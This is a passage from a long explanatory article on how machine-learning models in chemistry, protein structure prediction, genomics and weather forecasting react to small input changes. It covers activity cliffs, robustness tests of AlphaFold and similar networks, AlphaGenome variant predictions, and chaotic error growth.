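The restriction has a drawback, however. If physicians change their recommendation because a patient writes in a different style, they may have noticed something relevant, or they may be over-sensitive themselves. Their majority vote can't serve as the reference answer when it is also what's being tested, so someone has to decide from the medical content whether the recommendation *should* have changed.

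Clinicians also disagree with one another, by an amount that depends on what they are judging.

| What clinicians judged | Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Triage of unedited cases, in *Sense and Sensitivity* | Physicians | 92.7%; kappa from 0.67 to 0.79, depending on the question |
| Whether an edited pair is valid, for Chen and colleagues | Four physicians | Kappa 0.79 |
| Whether an interaction makes clinical sense, for Liao and colleagues | Five medical reviewers | All five agreed on 77%; kappa 0.82 |
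| Whether an edit to advice could change diagnosis or treatment, for Farrow and colleagues | Two of 12 reviewers for each edit | 69.2% |

The last row is the most relevant to whether a small edit matters, but the reviewers' 69.2% agreement is barely better than chance. They said yes 80% of the time, and two people who said yes at random that often would agree 68% of the time. Only five of the 12 reviewers were qualified doctors. The others were medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist.

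The two reviewers disagreed mainly on certain kinds of edit. They agreed every time on wrong doses, wrong thresholds and advice to wait when a patient needed care, although there were only nine examples of each. They agreed on 22% of the edits that involved invented evidence. In one case where they disagreed, an answer about hair transplants gave a correct survival rate for the grafts, and the edit credited it to a study that didn't exist. A physiotherapist said this wouldn't change the patient's treatment, since the answer already explained the risks and benefits. A doctor said it could, because the patient might be more willing to have the operation.

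## Similar molecules with very different measured potency

In drug research, a laboratory can measure whether a small edit changed the correct answer. The edit is a change to a molecule's structure, and the answer is the molecule's *potency* against a target, usually a protein. A common measure of potency is the inhibition constant, K_i. The lower the constant, the more tightly the molecule binds, so a smaller dose can block the target. Chemists compare potencies on a logarithmic scale:

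pK_i = −log₁₀(K_i in moles per litre)

A K_i of 1 nanomolar (nM) corresponds to a pK_i of 9 and a K_i of 1,000 nM to a pK_i of 6, so each tenfold difference in K_i is one log unit.

Chemists can't make and test every molecule, so they rely on the principle that similar compounds are likely to have similar properties. This is the continuity assumption applied to chemistry. Exceptions include *activity cliffs*, which are pairs of very similar molecules whose measured potencies against the same target differ greatly. *Investigating Graph Neural Networks and Classical Feature-Extraction Techniques* (Dablander, 2023) describes an inhibitor of factor Xa, an enzyme that helps blood to clot, that becomes almost a thousand times as potent when one hydroxyl group (an oxygen atom and a hydrogen atom) is added. Both measurements come from the same assay, so differences between laboratories can't explain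 the gap.

A drug molecule usually binds in a pocket of the protein, and a small edit can affect the fit in several ways. Surendran and Miranda-Quintana (2026) note in *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?* that the new atoms may clash with part of the protein, or the edit may disrupt a hydrogen bond, a weak attraction that helped hold the molecule in place. Dablander adds that an edit can change the molecule's three-dimensional shape, make it bind in a different position, or hold a flexible molecule in the shape that fits. He suggests that the hydroxyl group in the factor Xa pair may do the last of these.

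Small changes to a molecule can greatly change its potency because potency depends exponentially on binding energy. At room temperature, a tenfold difference in K_i corresponds to a difference in binding energy of about 5.7 kilojoules per mole. A thousandfold difference corresponds to about 17 kilojoules per mole, roughly a twentieth of the energy of a carbon-carbon single bond.

### Scoring how steep a cliff is

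The structure–activity landscape index, which Guha and Van Drie introduced in 2008, divides the difference in potency by the difference in structure:

index = |pK_i(A) − pK_i(B)| / (1 − similarity)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1. The index is the ratio behind the Lipschitz constant, taken for a single pair.

| Similarity | K_i of the two molecules | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 nM and 1,000 nM | 3 / 0.10 = 30 |
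| 0.50 | 1 nM and 1,000 nM | 3 / 0.50 = 6 |
| 0.90 | 1 nM and 10 nM | 1 / 0.10 = 10 |
| 0.98 | 1 nM and 10 nM | 1 / 0.02 = 50 |

The last pair's potencies differ only tenfold, but it has the highest index because its denominator is so small. Small changes in how a chemist calculates similarity can therefore reorder the list of cliffs. The index is undefined when the similarity is exactly 1, which can happen with mirror-image molecules if the similarity measure ignores handedness.

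### The similarity measure decides which pairs count

The Tanimoto coefficient, a popular measure of molecular similarity, compares two molecules' *fingerprints*, which list the small substructures in each. It is the number of substructures the molecules share divided by the number found in either. If each molecule has 38 and they share 36, the similarity is 36/40, or 0.9. Fingerprints often describe each atom together with its surroundings up to two bonds away, so changing an atom in the middle of a molecule tends to alter more substructures than changing one at the end. Changing a single atom can therefore leave the similarity above or below a 0.9 threshold, depending on where the atom is.

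*Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* (van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni, 2022) uses three measures of molecular similarity in its benchmark, MoleculeACE. The first compares the fingerprints of whole molecules, and the second compares those of their central frameworks. The third counts character edits between SMILES strings, which write molecules as lines of text. Two molecules count as similar if any score reaches 0.9, and as a cliff if their potencies also differ more than tenfold. The third measure has a weakness because one molecule can have many valid SMILES strings, and the distance depends on which one the software generates.

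Another approach uses *matched molecular pairs*, which share a core and differ at a single site. This needs no similarity score, but it does need size limits. Dablander allows the differing part to contain up to 13 non-hydrogen atoms, so the change can be much larger than one hydroxyl group. Van Tilborg and colleagues found that using matched pairs would have almost doubled their number of cliff compounds. It would also have missed about 11% of those they had already identified, according to *Correction to “Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs”* (2023), which they published after a software bug mislabelled some pairs.

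The potency threshold matters just as much. Dablander counted matched pairs for three targets:

| Target | Matched pairs | More than tenfold apart | At least a hundredfold apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine receptor D2 | 35,484 | 12.0% | 1.3% |
| Factor Xa | 21,292 | 30.9% | 8.9% |
| Main protease of the COVID-19 virus | 12,594 | 18.1% | 4.1% |

Most edits in these collections preserve potency to within a factor of ten, so the similarity principle usually holds.

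### How well models predict cliff compounds

MoleculeACE contains 35,633 different molecules and 30 sets of measurements, which the paper counts as 30 targets. A *cliff compound* is a molecule in at least one cliff pair. After the correction, cliff compounds made up 9% to 54% of each set. Van Tilborg and colleagues trained 720 models to predict potency and compared their errors on cliff compounds with their errors overall.

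Nearly all the models did worse on cliff compounds. The simpler methods, which use fingerprints or other features designed by chemists, generally beat deep networks that learn features from a SMILES string or a graph of atoms and bonds. A support vector machine using fingerprints did best on average. Its error was only 0.08 log units higher on cliff compounds than overall, although the gap reached 0.32 on one target.

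*GraphCliff* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models on the same benchmark. The errors below are averaged over the 30 sets and given in log units. An error of 1 means the prediction is off by a factor of ten.

| Model | Learns from | Error on cliff compounds | Error on other compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Fingerprint | 0.751 | 0.629 |
| GraphCliff | Graph | 0.757 | 0.619 |
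| Simple neural network | Fingerprint | 0.833 | 0.728 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | SMILES string | 0.871 | 0.678 |
| GCN, a graph network | Graph | 0.974 | 0.892 |
| MPNN, a graph network | Graph | 1.120 | 1.087 |

A tester who looked only at the gap between the two columns would rank MPNN first, but its gap is the smallest only because it performs poorly in both.

Kim and colleagues attribute the graph networks' trouble to repeated averaging. Each layer mixes every atom's numbers with those of its neighbours, which dilutes the effect of one altered atom in the structure the molecules share. Their own network, GraphCliff, adds a path that lets local information bypass this averaging.

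One example is a pair of molecules that differ at a single carbon, where a double-bonded oxygen replaces two hydrogens. This change raises K_i from 4.1 to 127 nM, a 31-fold loss of potency. Chemprop, an established graph network, had been trained on the weaker molecule and gave the two almost identical internal representations. It predicted about 19 nM for the stronger one, while GraphCliff predicted 3.9 nM. Across the benchmark, however, the support vector machine still performs slightly better than GraphCliff on cliff compounds.

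A graph network can separate similar molecules by potency in its internal representation without predicting their potency more accurately. Surendran and Miranda-Quintana trained graph networks with extra penalties for placing molecules of different potency close together in that representation. The molecules spread out by potency, but predictions showed no clear overall gain. On cliff compounds, the best penalty gave an average error of 0.762, about the same as GraphCliff's.

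These averages are also a weak test for over-invariance. Suppose two similar molecules have pK_i values of 6 and 7, and a model predicts 6.5 for both. The edit has no effect on its prediction, yet its error on each molecule is only 0.5, lower than any average in the table. Detecting over-invariance requires comparing a model's predictions for the two molecules in each pair.

### Predicting whether a pair is a cliff

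Dablander made this comparison with nine ordinary potency models. Each model predicted the potency of both molecules in a pair, and he counted the pair as a predicted cliff if the predictions differed enough. The models missed many real cliffs when neither potency was known. They found substantially more when he supplied the measured potency of one molecule, which chemists trying to improve a known compound often have. Graph features matched or beat the older features at classifying cliffs, but fingerprints remained best for predicting potency in general.

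Cliffs are so rare that a model can be highly accurate without detecting any. In the dopamine data, a program that always answered "no cliff" would be right 98.5% of the time, leaving out pairs whose potencies are between tenfold and a hundredfold apart. *Activity Cliff Prediction* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore reports the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random cliff a higher score than a random non-cliff, which is 0.5 for guessing. Its dataset, ACNet, has 21,352 cliffs and 423,282 other matched pairs across 190 targets. The other pairs work as control edits because they also differ at one site, but their potencies are less than tenfold apart.

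A simple neural network using fingerprints reached an AUC of 0.984 on the three targets with the most data, higher than every more complex network tested on them. On a mixture of targets, its AUC was 0.960 when Zhang and colleagues split the molecule pairs at random. When the test pairs involved targets absent from training, its AUC fell to 0.522, and the best of the four models reached only 0.579.

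That collapse is partly due to the test's design, because the models received two molecules and no description of the protein. The same edit can be a cliff for one protein and have little effect on potency for another, which is why Zhang and colleagues had to discard pairs from the mixture. Asking about an unseen target is like asking whether Maya's 18th birthday changes her ticket price without giving the museum's entry rule.

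Random splits can also inflate scores because the same molecule can appear in both training and test pairs. A very potent molecule can form cliffs with many similar but weaker molecules. If four of those pairs are in the training data and a fifth is in the test set, a model can get the fifth right by memorizing that pairs with this molecule are usually cliffs. Tamura, Miyao and Bajorath (2023), in *Large-scale prediction of activity cliffs using machine and deep learning methods*, measured how much this leakage helps. They set aside 20% of the molecules for each target, tested only on pairs made entirely from those, and discarded pairs that combined a set-aside molecule with one of the others.

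When training and test pairs shared no molecules, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on cliffs and non-cliffs) typically fell to about 0.6 or less. Guessing gives 0.5. With ordinary random splits, most methods had median scores of about 0.7 or higher across 100 targets. Even copying the label of the most similar training pair came close to the best methods, which fits the idea that much of the success came from molecules seen in training.

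### Knowing where to edit without knowing what to change

Cuccarese (2026), in *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry*, asked which positions on a molecule are prone to cliffs. He used 25 million matched pairs covering 50 targets, and scored each position by averaging a modified landscape index over its pairs:

|difference in log potency| / (atoms in the larger substituent + 1)

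A substituent is the part that differs between the two molecules, and its hydrogen atoms aren't counted. If potency changes by 2 log units when a fluorine replaces a hydrogen, the score is 2/2 = 1. If potency changes by the same amount when a nine-atom group replaces the hydrogen, the score is 2/10 = 0.2.

His model ranked the positions on each molecule with a quality score of 0.910, where 1 is perfect. Random ranking already scores 0.839 because a typical molecule has only four positions to rank. The model put the most cliff-prone position first 52.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% by chance. Using its ranking would cut the average number of positions a chemist must try from 3.1 to 2.1. The quality score was similar on unfamiliar molecular frameworks, at 0.913.

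A simpler method, which uses no machine learning, ranks positions by how small the rest of the molecule is. Dividing by size moved its score from better than chance (0.966) to worse than chance (0.791). Cuccarese explains that the recorded edits tend to be larger when the rest of the molecule is small, and larger edits change potency more.

He attributes the model's success to features describing the three-dimensional surroundings of each position. But in his own comparison, a model using only the number of atoms and rings in the framework reached 0.909, which suggests those features contribute little. Framework size also predicts the size of the recorded edits, which is the denominator of the score. The model may therefore be learning partly where chemists have made small edits, not only where small edits have large effects.

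Predicting which modification would matter most was much harder. Cuccarese ranked 11 types of modification, such as adding bulk or a hydrogen-bond donor, and compared the predicted order with the measured one. The average rank correlation was 0.268, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Even a model trained on shuffled labels reached 0.199. On new frameworks the correlation fell to −0.31, so the predicted order tended to be the reverse of the measured one.

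At 114 positions from outside the main database, the three types with the highest predicted impact included the most influential one 19.3% of the time, compared with 27.1% for random picks and 43.9% for deliberately varied picks. A position's sensitivity had almost no correlation with whether edits there raised or lowered potency. A chemist could use the model to choose where to experiment, but would still have to measure the new potency.

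### Measurement error and missing data

With laboratory measurements, nobody has to judge whether the answer changed. Two chemists who accept the same K_i values and threshold must agree on whether a pair of molecules qualifies as an activity cliff, whereas Farrow and colleagues' reviewers could disagree about whether an edit to medical advice mattered. But the measured values contain errors, and a large enough error can make a pair look like a cliff when it isn't one.

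Repeat measurements of one molecule show how large the errors can be. Van Tilborg and colleagues removed an average of 4.33% of molecules because their repeat values had a standard deviation above 1 log unit. Dablander discarded 174 molecules from the dopamine data because their repeat values were not within the same order of magnitude. The same difference between the values of two similar molecules could have been mistaken for a cliff.

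The next table shows how often noise alone would separate two equally potent molecules, if each is measured once and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Standard deviation of one measurement | Appear at least tenfold apart | Appear at least a hundredfold apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 log units | 1.8% | Almost never |
| 0.5 log units | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.7 log units | 31% | 4.3% |

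Dablander's counts for dopamine give a rough upper limit on the measurement error. Only 12.0% of those pairs were more than tenfold apart, and some of those differences must be real, so noise could produce at most that share. Under the same assumptions, this limits the standard deviation of the error to about 0.45 log units, or a factor of 2.8. At that limit, a tenfold difference is only about 1.6 standard deviations of the difference between two measurements, while a hundredfold difference is over 3. Noise could therefore explain a fair number of tenfold cliffs but few hundredfold ones, which is why ACNet leaves a gap between the two thresholds.

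The ceiling may be too low for data from different laboratories. Similar molecules often come from the same research group, and comparing their potencies largely cancels that group's systematic errors. MoleculeACE and ACNet both draw on ChEMBL, a public database that pools results from many sources. Zhang and colleagues used only K_i values because another common measure, IC₅₀, depends on the concentrations of enzyme and other ingredients in the experiment. Van Tilborg and colleagues acknowledge that undetectable noise may remain, and hope for tests on data from more uniform assays.

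Measurement noise also affects the models' scores. Even a perfect model would appear to make errors, because testers compare its predictions with imperfect measurements. It would appear to do worse on cliff compounds, because choosing pairs with large measured differences favours molecules with large measurement errors. Part of the gap in the MoleculeACE results may therefore come from errors in the labels. Deleting every cliff as a suspected mistake would be a poor remedy, because it can discard a great deal of real information about how molecules bind, as Dablander notes.

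Published data are also selective. Chemists choose which molecules to make and may be less likely to publish failures, so the share of cliffs in a database doesn't estimate how often a random edit would produce one. Data cleaning can remove more cases. Dablander used only exact values from ChEMBL and left out entries recorded as "greater than" some concentration, which is how laboratories often report a molecule too weak to measure precisely. A pair could therefore be missing from the data because the edit destroyed binding altogether.

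## Mutations that change proteins and gene activity

A protein is a chain built from 20 types of amino acid, and each amino acid in the chain is called a *residue*. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which the protein's function depends on. A *point mutation* replaces one residue with another, and the unmutated protein is called the *wild type*. Structure prediction networks such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold take the sequence as a string of letters and output a position for each atom. A tester can therefore simulate a point mutation by changing one letter and measure how much the predicted shape changes.

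Most single mutations barely affect a protein's shape. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern, 2026) cites estimates that 50% to 80% of possible mutations leave the folded structure essentially intact, and that about 35% stop the protein from working. Proteins have to tolerate some changes because cells insert the wrong residue about once in every 1,000 to 10,000. At those rates, 4% to 33% of the copies of a 400-residue protein contain at least one error. A residue on the surface often has room for a replacement of a different size, but a bulky replacement in the tightly packed core can push its neighbours apart.

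The correct answer also depends on whether the question is about shape or function. In sickle cell anaemia, a valine replaces a glutamate in haemoglobin, and the molecules clump together and deform red blood cells. A network could be right to predict almost the same shape for the normal and mutant molecules, but a user would be wrong to conclude that the mutation is harmless.

A changed prediction shows over-sensitivity only if the real protein keeps its shape. The early tests assumed that it does. A model shows over-invariance only if the real protein changes shape but the prediction stays the same.

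### Five new residues and a different prediction

*Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust* (Jha, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2021) tested RoseTTAFold, an open-source rival of AlphaFold. *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (Alkhouri, Jha and colleagues, 2023) ran a similar test on AlphaFold with 111 proteins linked to COVID-19. Both teams searched for changes to five residues, out of hundreds or thousands, that would alter the predicted structure as much as possible.

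To keep the edits small, they limited the *BLOSUM62 distance* between the two sequences. BLOSUM62 is a table that scores every pair of amino acids by how often one replaces the other in matching stretches of proteins. Common replacements get higher scores than rare ones. The distance adds up the loss in score at each position:

distance(S, S′) = Σ [B(sᵢ, sᵢ) − B(sᵢ, sᵢ′)]

Here sᵢ and sᵢ′ are the old and new residues at position *i*, and B is their score in the table. An unchanged residue adds nothing. Alkhouri and colleagues give several example edits, and the table shows the calculation for three of them, each of which replaces four neighbouring residues.

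| Original residues | New residues | Originals scored against themselves | Originals scored against the new residues | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKID | IRVP | 4 + 5 + 4 + 6 = 19 | 3 + 2 + 3 − 1 = 7 | 12 |
| MDLF | FGCY | 5 + 6 + 4 + 6 = 21 | 0 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 1 | 20 |
| MDLF | DVPS | 21 | −3 − 3 − 3 − 2 = −11 | 32 |

Both studies set the limit at 20, which allows the change from MDLF to FGCY but not the one to DVPS.

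The teams aligned the structures predicted before and after each edit and calculated the root-mean-square distance between matching residues in ångströms (Å). A carbon–carbon single bond is about 1.5 Å long. RoseTTAFold's predictions moved by 0.119 to 34.162 Å, depending on the protein, and AlphaFold's by 1.011 to 49.531 Å. Alkhouri and colleagues also report the Global Distance Test, which averages the shares of residues that stay within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their old positions. The average score was about 34%, where 100% means every residue stayed within 1 Å.

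Both teams counted large shifts as failures because they expected the real mutants to keep nearly the same structure. They cite the finding that two proteins sharing half their residues typically align to within about 1 Å. They also acknowledge rare exceptions in which a small change alters the whole fold.

Natural proteins are weak evidence about these mutants, though. Evolution has removed many of the variants that fold badly, and the BLOSUM62 scores come from replacements that survived. The distance also ignores position, so a replacement in the packed core counts the same as one at a loose end of the chain. Neither team had any measured structures of the edited proteins to compare with the predictions.

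Jha and colleagues compared RoseTTAFold's predictions for the original proteins with the measured structures and found that the predictions that shifted most under attack tended to be the least accurate. The correlation between their robustness measure and the original error had a magnitude of 0.917. Users can therefore treat a large shift as a reason to distrust the original prediction, regardless of the mutant's actual structure.

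Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *AF2-Mutation*, limited their edits to three residues, but allowed insertions and deletions as well as replacements. They scored AlphaFold2 with the Local Distance Difference Test (lDDT), which compares distances between nearby atoms on a scale from 0 to 100. Their search made this quantity as negative as it could:

lDDT(prediction for the mutant, measured wild type) − lDDT(prediction for the wild type, measured wild type)

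Both terms of the formula use the measured wild-type structure as the reference. If a mutation changed the protein's structure and AlphaFold2 predicted the new structure perfectly, the formula would still score the prediction as worse.

Replacements alone lowered the score by an average of 4.4 points. Mixed edits lowered it by an average of 10.76, and by as much as 46.61 for one protein. For these figures, Yuan and colleagues looked up related proteins again after the edit, since AlphaFold2 relies on an alignment of related sequences. When they patched the old alignment instead to save time, mixed edits appeared to lower the score by 33.28 points, so most of that drop came from the shortcut.

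Yuan and colleagues interpret large shifts differently in a case study of the protein SPNS2. The search picked out biologically important residues, and they suggest that the new predictions may point to alternative shapes the protein can take. This interpretation may be right, but it undermines the assumption that a large shift is an error.

### Comparing predictions with measured mutants

Liu and colleagues compared AlphaFold3's predictions with experimental structures of mutants. They collected 6,967 pairs of wild-type and mutant sequences that differ in one residue and both have structures solved by X-ray crystallography.

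Two crystals of the same protein don't give exactly the same structure, so some of the difference between a wild type and its mutant has nothing to do with the mutation. Liu and colleagues therefore used only wild types with at least five separate structures. For each residue, they measured how much its distances to neighbouring residues differed from one structure to another, and calculated

normalised deformation = (average difference between wild type and mutant) / (average difference between repeats of the wild type)

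A value of 1 means that the mutation changed the structure no more than repeating the experiment would. The average at the mutated residue was about 2, but many mutations had values close to 1 even there, and a small fraction had much higher values. The effect faded with distance and was nearly at the baseline by 12 to 15 Å from the mutation.

Across all pairs, the deformation AlphaFold3 predicted at the mutated residue had a correlation of 0.75 with the real deformation. But differences between repeats of the wild type, which contain no information about the mutation, correlated with the real deformation about as well, so the 0.75 doesn't show that AlphaFold3 predicted the mutation's effect.

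A network can ignore mutations and still achieve a high correlation because some parts of a protein are much more flexible than others. Suppose repeat structures of the same protein differ by 1.0 Å at a loose loop and by 0.1 Å in a rigid core, while mutants differ from the wild type by 1.1 Å at the loop and by 0.3 Å in the core. A network that ignored both mutations could predict 1.0 and 0.1 Å. It would correctly rank the loop above the core, and its correlation over many such sites would be high, but it would miss that the core mutation tripled the deformation.

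Dividing by the baseline removes this advantage and lowers AlphaFold3's correlation to about 0.55. The correlation is only about 0.2 for mutations whose deformation was more than five standard deviations above the baseline. In one potassium channel, replacing an aspartate with an asparagine clearly deformed the real structure, but AlphaFold3's prediction stayed about as close to the wild type as another wild-type crystal would. Boltz-2, a similar network, gave similar results overall.

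Selecting only strong deformations narrows the range of the data, and that alone can lower a correlation. But Liu and colleagues found that the change in how much of the protein's surface is exposed to water had a correlation of about 0.6 with the deformation, which hardly fell for strong deformations. This change in exposure can't serve as a predictor, because calculating it requires the mutant's structure. It also comes from the same crystals as the deformation, so errors in a crystal structure could affect both. Even so, the steady correlation suggests that the narrower range isn't the main reason for AlphaFold3's decline.

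The result may even overstate AlphaFold3's performance, since many of the mutants were in its training data. For 181 mutants outside the training data, the correlation was consistently lower and became negative for the strongest deformations. Using only high-confidence predictions didn't improve the correlation.

These structures leave out many of the most damaging mutations. A protein that no longer folds is unlikely to crystallise, and Liu and colleagues note that researchers tend to place mutations in flexible, exposed regions. The data can therefore show that AlphaFold3 misses strong local deformations, but we can't use them to estimate how often a random mutation destroys the fold.

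### Replacing much of the protein

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) expected disruptive mutations to change the predicted structure and counted it as a fault when they didn't. They chose 200 proteins released after AlphaFold3's training data ended and replaced 5% to 70% of the residues with deliberately disruptive ones, mostly near the middle of the chain. They counted structures as having the same fold if their TM-score, which compares overall shapes on a scale from 0 to 1, was at least 0.5.

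On average, single-chain proteins still had the same predicted fold after 40% of their residues were replaced. Most also kept it after losing 10% of their residues. ESMFold, a network that doesn't use alignments of related proteins, changed its predictions after far fewer replacements. Feldman and colleagues caution that ESMFold's new structures may not be correct either.

They also mutated 15 proteins that can switch between folds, targeting regions known to be involved in the switch. AlphaFold3's predictions again mostly stayed the same. This result is not conclusive, because a disruptive mutation in a switching region does not necessarily produce the protein's other known fold.

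Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that none of the mutants has a measured structure. Still, it is hard to believe that most of the proteins would keep their shape after 40% of their residues were replaced with ones chosen to disrupt them. Many would likely have no stable fold, which a single static structure can't represent well. A low AlphaFold3 confidence score can flag an unreliable prediction, but with 20% of residues replaced the score still averaged 0.62, just above the 0.6 that researchers commonly treat as high confidence. The average did fall as more residues were replaced, but it dropped below that threshold only at 40%.

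AlphaFold looks far too sensitive in the test by Alkhouri and colleagues and far too rigid in the one by Feldman and colleagues. Different methods explain part of the contradiction. Alkhouri and colleagues sampled many edits and kept the one that moved the prediction furthest, while Feldman and colleagues applied a fixed procedure. The measures also behave differently, since a long, loose tail that shifts can produce a huge root-mean-square distance without changing the overall fold. The tests also used different versions of AlphaFold.

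### Drugs that no longer fit

*Co-folding* models predict a protein's structure together with the position of a small molecule, such as a drug, that binds to it. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four of these models on CDK2, a protein that binds the cell's energy-carrying molecule ATP. They made three mutated versions of CDK2, each with changes to the 11 residues that touch ATP. The first changed them all to glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. The second changed them all to phenylalanine, which filled the binding pocket with bulky rings. The third replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity.

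They then simulated the motion of the atoms to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

| Change to the pocket | ATP bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All placed ATP in the pocket |
| All glycine | 42% | All kept it there in much the same position |
| All phenylalanine | 0% | Two kept it fully inside, and the others still favoured the pocket |
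| Dissimilar residues | 0% | Models kept it in the original pocket |

The simulation supports Masters and colleagues' criticism for the mutations to phenylalanine and to dissimilar residues. Some of those predictions had overlapping atoms. The glycine result is much weaker evidence of over-invariance. ATP still stayed bound 42% of the time, so predicting it in the pocket was reasonable.

The simulations also change the conclusion from a second test, in which Masters and colleagues tried to block contact by modifying the drug-like molecule instead of the protein. They attached methyl groups (a carbon and three hydrogens) one at a time to glucose in the pocket of an enzyme. One model, Chai-1, moved the glucose completely out of the pocket after the first methyl group, which they describe as the expected response. But in the simulation, unmodified glucose was bound 91% of the time, glucose with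 one methyl group 81%, and glucose with two 6%. Chai-1 was therefore probably over-sensitive to the first edit, while Boltz-1, which kept even the fully modified glucose near the pocket, was over-invariant to later ones.

Simulations rely on approximate forces, and this one's figure of 61% for unmodified ATP suggests that its percentages are more useful for comparing edits than for estimating real binding.

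In a larger test of AlphaFold3 alone, Masters and colleagues applied the three kinds of mutation to 285 complexes. Among the model's more confident predictions, 78% put the molecule within 2 Å of its measured position before the mutations, and 42% to 52% still did afterwards. This is partly because much of the input to these models stays the same after the mutations. The input includes related proteins and known structures, and a protein with a disrupted pocket still has the same closest relatives.

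### Predicting the change in binding energy

Some models predict how much a mutation strengthens or weakens the binding between two proteins. *Benchmarking AlphaFold3's protein-protein complex accuracy and machine learning prediction reliability* (Wee and Wei, 2024) tests such predictions on 8,330 mutations in 317 protein complexes. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured changes in binding energy when they used structures from AlphaFold3, and 0.88 when they used experimental structures.

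This doesn't contradict the poor results for mutant structures, because AlphaFold3 supplied only one structure for each of the 317 complexes. A separate model, trained on measured energy changes, estimated each mutation's effect. Wee and Wei used cross-validation, repeatedly training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest. If mutations of the same complex appeared in both the training and test data, the score may be inflated, as with the random splits of molecule pairs.

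The typical error rose from 0.937 to 1.025 kilocalories per mole with AlphaFold3's structures. Wee and Wei call this an 8.6% increase, but it is 9.4% of the original error. The larger error corresponds to a factor of about 5.6 in binding strength, so the prediction for a single mutation is still considerably uncertain, even with a correlation of 0.86.

*Predicting mutational effects on protein binding from folding energy* (2025) used AlphaFold3 only to predict the shapes of the two proteins before they bind. The predicted shapes did not significantly change how well the method ranked mutations within each complex, although several other measures improved.

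Recognising that a mutation is harmful seems to be easier than predicting what it does to the protein. Liu and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.80 to 0.92 for models that identify disease-causing mutations. For predictions of changes in physical properties, they cite best correlations of only 0.4 to 0.5 on a large collection of laboratory tests.

### Single letters in DNA

Mutations can also change how much of a protein a cell makes. Only about 2% of the human genome's roughly 3 billion pairs of DNA letters code for proteins (Kohli and Avsec, 2026, *AlphaGenome Atlas*). Some of the rest controls when and where genes are active, so changing one letter there can alter a gene's activity without changing the protein's sequence.

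AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model, takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts gene activity and many related measurements. It estimates a variant's effect by comparing its predictions for the reference sequence and the altered one. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* describes a variant on chromosome 22 that replaces an A with a C. People with the C tend to have lower activity of the gene *APOL4*, and AlphaGenome correctly predicts a decrease. The model's output also suggests that the C lowers the gene's activity by disrupting a signal for where the cell should cut and rejoin the gene's RNA copy.

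According to Science Media Centre Spain's *AlphaGenome, an AI tool from Google, predicts the impact of variations* (2026), AlphaGenome matched or beat existing models in 25 of 26 tests, but this doesn't show how often its predictions are right. *BEND 2.0* (2026) compares AlphaGenome's predictions with the measured effects of mutations in 128 stretches of DNA that regulate genes, in one line of liver cells and one of blood cells. The correlation was 0.532 for a mutation's average effect across the two cell lines and 0.398 for the difference in effect between them.

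The lower figure matters because the same letter change can have a large effect in one cell type and almost none in another, so the correct answer depends on the cell as well as the edit. Part of the gap may come from measurement noise, which no model can predict. Subtracting one noisy result from another often leaves a noisier figure than averaging them. AlphaGenome was also not trained on these measurements, which makes the test harder but fairer.

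In September 2026, Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome Atlas, a catalogue of AlphaGenome's predictions. *GIA* (2026) says it covers about 9 billion single-letter variants, three alternatives for each of 3 billion positions. Researchers can use it to choose which variants to study, but it can't serve as an oracle for testing AlphaGenome because it contains the model's own predictions.

### Which mutations should change the prediction

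Liu and colleagues' measurements support the expectation behind the early robustness tests for most single replacements in proteins that still fold. These mutations cause only small, local changes in the real structure, so a network is probably over-sensitive if one of them moves its prediction by tens of ångströms throughout the protein.

In the same measurements, AlphaFold3 and Boltz-2 show the opposite fault on the minority of mutations that strongly deform their surroundings, often predicting a structure close to the wild type. Robust image classifiers similarly kept a digit's old label when people saw a new digit. Because these mutations are uncommon, a network can miss most of them and still have a good average score. Average scores can hide potency models' failures on activity cliffs in the same way.

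The measurements don't settle who is right about the five-residue edits. Replacing five neighbouring residues could disturb a protein much more than replacing one, and the effect would depend on where they are. Someone would have to make those mutants and determine their structures, or at least check whether they still fold. Until then, a large shift in the prediction shows that the network reacts strongly to the edit, but not that this reaction is wrong.

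## Chaotic systems and controllers with switching points

Researchers can make a mutant protein and compare it with the original, but they can't do the same with the weather because there is only one atmosphere. To find out how a slight change in today's wind would affect the weather in two weeks, they simulate the atmosphere with and without the change.

Weather is *chaotic*, meaning that small differences in the starting state grow roughly exponentially until the two versions have little in common. If a difference doubles every two days, then

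difference after t days = starting difference × 2^(t/2)

A forecast error that doubles every two days is 128 times as large after 14 days. An error of 0.1°C would grow to 12.8°C if it didn't level off first. Growth stops once the two forecasts differ about as much as two random days from the same season.

The map from the starting state to the later state is still continuous, because a small enough starting difference keeps the later difference below any chosen size. But its Lipschitz constant doubles every two days, as the error does, so a 14-day forecast could satisfy EASA's stability formula only if δ were no larger than ε/128. A model that passed with a much larger δ would understate how fast small differences grow in real weather.

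With steady doubling, better measurements would always extend the forecast. Cutting the starting error by a factor of 1,000 would add ten doublings, or about 20 days. Many weather researchers use the term *butterfly effect* for the stronger claim that very small errors grow faster than large ones, especially in storm clouds, and then spread to larger scales. If so, each cut in the starting error adds less time than the last, which puts a fixed limit on forecasting. If growth kept accelerating for ever smaller errors, the map would stop being continuous at that limit, since no starting difference would be small enough to keep the later difference small.

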